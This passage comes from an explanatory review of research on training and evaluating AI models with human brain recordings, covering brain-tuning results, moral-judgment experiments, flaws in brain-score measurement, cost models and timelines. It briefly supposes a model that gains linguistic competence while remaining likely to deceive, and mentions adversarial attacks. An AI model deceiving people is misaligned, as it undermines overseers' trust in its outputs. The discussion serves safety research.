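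The researchers also trained a third group of models to predict the scans better. These brain-tuned models beat the shuffled control in every setting, but that control had been trained in a way meant to remove information, so the untouched model is a more demanding comparison. The brain-tuned models had a significant overall advantage over the untouched model in four of the six combinations of model and data set, though the untouched model did better in some settings.

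Merlin and Toneva mention safety and trustworthiness as reasons for interest in brain-aligned models, but their tests cover linguistic competence, and a model could get better at grammar while remaining just as likely to deceive.

### Moral judgment

The experiment closest to the hoped-for brain-informed process supervision was also the least successful. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI data from people who had read short scenarios and rated how moral the actions in them were, from 1 to 4. The researchers tuned four BERT-type models, with between 108 million and 864 million parameters, to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, to answer questions about everyday morality from the ETHICS benchmark, or to do both. They did 450 training runs.

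The table gives average results for the three larger models. The accuracy columns compare tuning on ETHICS alone with tuning on ETHICS and fMRI, and the brain-score columns compare the untuned model with one tuned on both.

| Model | Accuracy, ETHICS alone | Accuracy, with fMRI | Brain score, untuned | Brain score, tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
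| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The differences in accuracy look larger than they are, because some of the averages come from only three or four runs and individual runs varied widely. The accuracy of DeBERTa tuned on ETHICS alone ranged from about 50% to 90%. Karpov and colleagues found no consistent improvement in accuracy from the brain data and no significant improvement in brain scores. Brain scores were also no higher for regions associated with moral reasoning than for the visual regions used as a control.

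This is weak evidence against the idea. The hypothesis was that a model would judge moral situations better if its representations of them were more human-like, but the tuning never made the representations more human-like. Karpov and colleagues conclude that researchers need more recordings of moral reasoning, which fits the speech experiments, where tuning helped more when there was more data. The models were also small and old by current standards. Ying and colleagues have since shown that brain-tuning works on models more than a hundred times as large, but nobody seems to have tried it at that scale with recordings of moral reasoning.

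### Human judgments without a scanner

Researchers can also shape a model's representations by asking people what they think is similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for vision in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), using data from a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Fitting a network directly to these choices made it worse at other tasks because it disrupted fine distinctions the network had already learned. The researchers therefore adjusted the broad arrangement of concepts while preserving the fine distinctions among similar ones. The adjusted networks were better at learning from few examples and at spotting anomalies.

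In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate people's judgments, then used it to refine the representations of several leading vision models. This let a limited set of human judgments influence training on a much larger set of images. The refined models agreed better with people about which things are alike and were more often uncertain where people were. They also did better on a range of ordinary tasks and on images unlike those in their training data.

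Robustness to unfamiliar images is one of the main benefits supporters expect from brain data, but here it came from a task people can do on a web page. Brain recordings may still have an advantage where people can't report what they are doing. The vision and speech experiments don't test this, because people can easily say what is in a picture or repeat what they heard.

### The missing experiment

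The most important missing evidence for training on brain data is a safety-relevant gain over the best method that uses behavior alone. A convincing experiment would train three copies of the same model: one on brain recordings, one on human judgments that cost about as much to collect, and one on shuffled recordings, to rule out generic regularization as the cause of any gain. Researchers would then test all three on a safety-relevant property, such as resistance to strong attacks or honesty under pressure, and check that any difference wasn't just a difference in capability.

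For vision, Mineault and colleagues recommend several projects that would make such a test possible:

- Record how neurons respond to adversarial images, and use the responses to choose the next images during the same session.
- Build digital twins from these recordings, and combine the recordings with adversarial training so that the twins are themselves robust.
- Run large online experiments to find out which alterations to an image fool people, and by how much.
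- Compare the resulting networks with state-of-the-art defenses, on several kinds of attack and on unfamiliar images.
- Collect larger recordings with richer, changing stimuli, and extend the work to hearing and touch.

The first of these may matter most. If the brain has a way of resisting adversarial alterations, researchers are more likely to find it by recording neurons' responses to altered pictures than to ordinary ones.

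## The skeptics' case on measurement, cost and time

Skeptics also argue on practical grounds that brain scores may not measure what they seem to, that brain data cost too much for what they add, and that neuroscience moves too slowly to affect the AI systems people worry about. The measurement objection applies to both training and evaluation, while the other two apply mainly to training, because an evaluation can reuse existing recordings.

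### High scores without brain-like processing

If a network worked the way the brain does, its internal activity would predict brain recordings. But Guest and Martin (2023) point out that a network that predicts brain recordings may not work the way the brain does, because very different mechanisms can produce correlated activity. Bowers and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism of work on vision. In ordinary photographs, an object's texture and shape tend to go together, so a network that recognizes objects by texture might score well at predicting activity in a brain area that responds to shape.

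Some of the evidence for this objection comes from the supporters' own roadmap. It plots image networks' scores on Brain-Score, the public benchmark, for nine sets of recordings from visual areas. The scores stayed flat for about six years, while other AI benchmarks went from hard to nearly solved. The roadmap gives three possible reasons: the networks are too similar, the scores don't distinguish between them, or the scores are too noisy.

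The last two have some support. Antonello and Huth compared a language model trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. The two were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people who spoke only English and were listening to podcasts. Since those people were not translating German, a good score is poor evidence that a model's training goal is also the brain's. Small changes in how researchers compute the score can also change how the models rank. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found that networks whose activity varies along more dimensions tend to score higher, which may only mean that the regression has more dimensions to use in fitting the brain data.

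### A confound in language-model scores

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) argued against relying too heavily on brain scores. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three widely used data sets and showed in detail how a model with no information about language can score well. In one data set, ten people read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time.

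Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a voxel reads 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 during the four sentences of one passage, and about 0.2 throughout the next. If a researcher shuffles all the sentences before dividing them, the third sentence may end up in the test set while its neighbors are used to fit the regression. The regression can then predict 1.2 by averaging the neighbors' readings, whatever the sentence means, as long as the language model's activity is similar for nearby sentences. Holding out the whole passage prevents this, because none of its readings are used for fitting.

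Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained only this kind of information. It assigned similar numbers to neighboring sentences and unrelated numbers to different passages. With shuffled data, it predicted the recordings about as well as the language model GPT-2 XL, or better, on all three data sets. When the researchers held out whole passages, the baseline's score fell to zero because its numbers for one passage were unrelated to its numbers for any other. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed above zero.

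Shuffling had affected an influential result from Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), who reported that models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. They took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, they found no reliable correlation between the two abilities among models that take context into account.

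Even with whole passages held out, position in the passage and the rate at which words arrived explained over 80% of what GPT-2 XL could predict in two of the data sets. In the third, they did so together with fixed word vectors, which ignore context. For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate alone explained more than 98%, so its surprisingly high scores are not evidence that the architecture is brain-like.

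These data sets are small, with five to ten people each. Hadidi and colleagues don't dismiss the whole field. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its data. Antonello and colleagues, for example, tested their encoding models on whole stories instead.

A stricter analysis was more damaging. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set four tests for language models, using three main sets of electrical and magnetic brain recordings. A model had to:

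- predict held-out recordings better than random or scrambled substitutes
- reproduce the pattern of agreement between brains
- get worse at predicting the relevant brain responses when Jia removed a particular feature from it
- come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings

No model passed any of the four tests. Often a model's activity did just as well when it was shifted out of step with the words. The method can detect agreement when it exists, since recordings from repeated sessions in one data set passed the second test when compared with each other. But recordings from different people in another data set failed it, so part of the problem may be the data. Most of the comparisons on the first test came from a single data set. In the study by Ying and colleagues, brain-tuning did better against a similar control.

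### Choosing the models and the pictures

Scores also depend on which models and stimuli researchers choose. In the 2026 Re-Align challenge, a Blue team tried to make networks look as similar as possible, and a Red team tried to make them look different. The Blue team made 81 attempts and the Red team made 90, according to the Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports*.

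A leading Blue entry came from a search for the group of models with the highest total similarity, which selected small convolutional networks rather than the newer vision transformers. A leading Red entry used stimuli with a restricted range of meaning. CKA scores depend mostly on differences between categories, such as animals and vehicles, so the networks look less alike when the stimuli lack those differences.

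These entries compared artificial networks with one another, but researchers use the same measures to compare networks with brains. If a developer could choose the pictures for a safety test, the result would be weak evidence of safety. An outside body would have to set the pictures and the measure in advance.

### Better tests

One remedy is to choose stimuli for which rival models' predictions differ. For example, a texture-based network and a shape-based one may predict the same response to a photograph of a cat but different responses to an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. The roadmap recommends building benchmarks this way from the start.

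Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a standard for how similar a model should be to brains. A model passes if it differs from several brains no more than they differ from each other, and if its behavior is also indistinguishable from theirs.

By this standard, some familiar tests leave models little room to improve. On common recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, models already reach about 90% of the agreement between animals, which might help explain why Brain-Score results have been flat. Models fall far short of the agreement between animals in the monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, so there is still room to tell them apart there.

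The proposal has two weaknesses as a safety test. It treats a failure to find a difference as agreement, and three people give only three pairs of brains to compare, so a model could pass because there is too little data to detect a difference. It would also fail any model that is better than people at the task, whether or not the model is safe.

A third remedy is to look at what a model predicts as well as how accurately. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used fMRI from eight people who had each seen the same 515 pictures several times. To find the reliable part of each person's response, they split the repeated responses into two halves and looked for patterns of activity in one half that the other half could predict. They then checked which of these patterns appeared in responses predicted from another person's brain and which in responses predicted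 from a vision model.

In some cases, trained networks and untrained ones with random parameters had similar prediction accuracy but recovered different patterns. An ordinary brain score would not have shown this difference. The study covered only early and intermediate visual areas, though, and nobody has shown that a model with a more human profile behaves more safely.

The measurement objection is stronger against using brain data to evaluate models than against using it to train them. A developer who trains on brain data can check whether the model's behavior improves, even if the brain score is flawed. An evaluation relies on the score itself, and language models can currently get high scores too easily for the wrong reasons.

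### What a brain recording is worth

One way for brain data to justify their cost is to provide more information for the money than behavior does. These rates from the roadmap show how hard that is:

| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 39 |
| Speech decoded from electrodes | 8.7–13.3 |
| Pictures or text decoded from fMRI | 3.2–7.0 |
| Spelling decoded from scalp electrodes (EEG) | 1.3 |

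An hour of someone talking carries about 6 to 12 times as much information as decoders have extracted from an hour of fMRI. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and it may overstate how much the scanner contributes, since decoding the text a person is hearing recovers information the developer already had. The scanner also needs a special room, technicians and coolant.

Pitkow and colleagues ask how many extra task labels, such as names for pictures, a brain recording can replace. In their model, the brain responds to some dimensions of the input and ignores the rest. A learner first uses recordings to work out which dimensions those are. It then learns the task from labels, with a penalty for relying on dimensions the brain ignores. The exchange rate is the number of extra labels that would reduce the error as much as one brain sample does. When labels are already plentiful,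 it is roughly

exchange rate = share ignored × task noise / (mismatch × brain samples + difficulty)

"Share ignored" is the fraction of input dimensions that don't affect the recorded activity. "Task noise" is the unpredictable variation in the labels. "Mismatch" reflects how much the task depends on things missing from the recordings, and "difficulty" reflects how hard the brain data is to use.

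Each brain sample is worth less as the collection grows, because the number of samples is in the denominator. With invented values of 0.9 for the share, 1 for task noise, 0.0001 for the mismatch and 0.1 for the difficulty, 1,000 brain samples are worth 4.5 labels each, or 4,500 in total. At 10,000 samples, each is worth about 0.8 labels, for a total of about 8,200. The total never passes 9,000, however many samples are added. As the total nears that limit, the learner already has a good idea of what the brain ignores, and more recordings can't supply information that is missing from the brain data.

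Brain recordings help a model learn by showing which features the brain ignores, since those features are probably irrelevant to the task. When the brain does respond to a feature, the model still needs labels to learn how that feature affects the answer, and with enough data the recordings add nothing there. The benefit from ignored features fits the robustness results in vision, because a network that ignores irrelevant detail is harder to disrupt by changing that detail. But Pitkow and colleagues also find that brain data make the model worse for some adversarial inputs.

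They then ask when a developer with a fixed budget should buy any brain data at all. With a large budget, the condition is that F is greater than 1, where

F = (label cost / brain-sample cost) × share ignored × (task noise / difficulty)

If a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label and the brain ignores 90% of the input dimensions, the first two terms of F multiply to 0.045. Brain data is then worth buying only if task noise is more than about 22 times the difficulty, which brings F above 1. In the invented example, task noise is only 10 times the difficulty, so F is 0.45 and the developer should spend everything on labels. An F just above 1 saves little, and even at an F of 4 the saving is a quarter of the most that brain data could provide. In a simulated fMRI study with assumptions chosen to favor brain data, collecting no brain data was best once the cost ratio reached 20.

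The model is linear, unlike real brains and networks, so its thresholds shouldn't guide an actual budget. Its more general lesson, that brain data are most useful in small amounts for tasks with few or poor labels, is probably sounder.

### Abilities with few labels

That is also where supporters now want to use them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) uses its title phrase for brain functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from it, such as monitoring one's own performance, switching strategies, social reasoning and emotional intelligence. In the formula for F, scarce labels are expensive, and a higher label cost makes brain data more attractive. But the difficulty may also rise, because a recording of someone doubting their own answer is probably harder to interpret than one of someone looking at a dog.

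The brain data needed to align AI models don't exist yet. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola surveyed 21 collections with many hours of scanning per person and found that most cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. They propose recording about 500 hours as a first milestone, then using the results to decide whether to collect much more. They base that figure on data sets that neuroscientists have found worth reusing. Nobody has the scaling laws to predict how much data an AI model would need.

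Brain recordings are also only one of the three kinds of data they recommend. The others are cognitive models fitted to large behavioral experiments, and records of how people work through a problem, such as their eye movements or what they say while thinking aloud. Neither needs a scanner, so brain data would have to outperform both, in addition to ordinary labels.

Obtaining consent and protecting privacy add to the cost. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers reuse recordings that hospitals and laboratories collected for narrower purposes, sometimes decades ago, and combine them with data from commercial headsets. It argues that people have a stronger claim to protection for brain data than for text or images. The problem is worse for AI safety because the most useful recordings would be of people lying, making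 moral judgments or hiding their intentions.

### Neuroscience and AI timelines

The roadmap estimates that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, which they use mostly in animals. It estimates that AI computing power doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, computing power would grow between 75-fold and 1,350-fold in the time it takes the number of neurons recorded with electrodes to double.

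Models' abilities have also grown quickly. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola cite measurements of the longest software tasks that models complete half the time. For GPT-4, these were tasks that take people 4 minutes. For Anthropic's Mythos, they were tasks that take people 16 hours, a 240-fold increase.

How much this gap matters depends on when far more capable AI arrives. If it arrived in two years, the roadmap's trends imply that electrode recordings would by then have grown by only about 30% and imaging about 2.4-fold, while computing power would have grown 5- to 16-fold.

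Neuron counts are an imperfect guide, since fMRI doesn't record single neurons and Ying and colleagues were able to tune very large models on existing scans. The more serious delay is in collecting the right kind of recordings, training on them and finding out whether the resulting models are safer. The roadmap, published in 2024, proposed coordinated projects that would take up to seven years, or until about 2031.

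Supporters of the approach accept that neuroscience has been too slow and want to speed it up. According to the roadmap, enough funding could cut the doubling time for the number of neurons recorded with electrodes to two years, so the number would grow about 11-fold over seven years instead of 2.5-fold. This would still be far slower than the growth in computing power, and it would help safety only if the most dangerous systems are still many years away or governments and companies slow AI down.

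The other reply is that the money wouldn't be wasted, because neuroscience and medicine would benefit anyway. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue that their data would be valuable even if ordinary AI research closed the gaps first. These benefits are a good reason to fund neuroscience, but they don't make brain data a better use of a safety budget.

Evaluating models against brain data is delayed less where recordings already exist, but tests of how a model represents deceit or moral judgment would mostly have to wait for new recordings.
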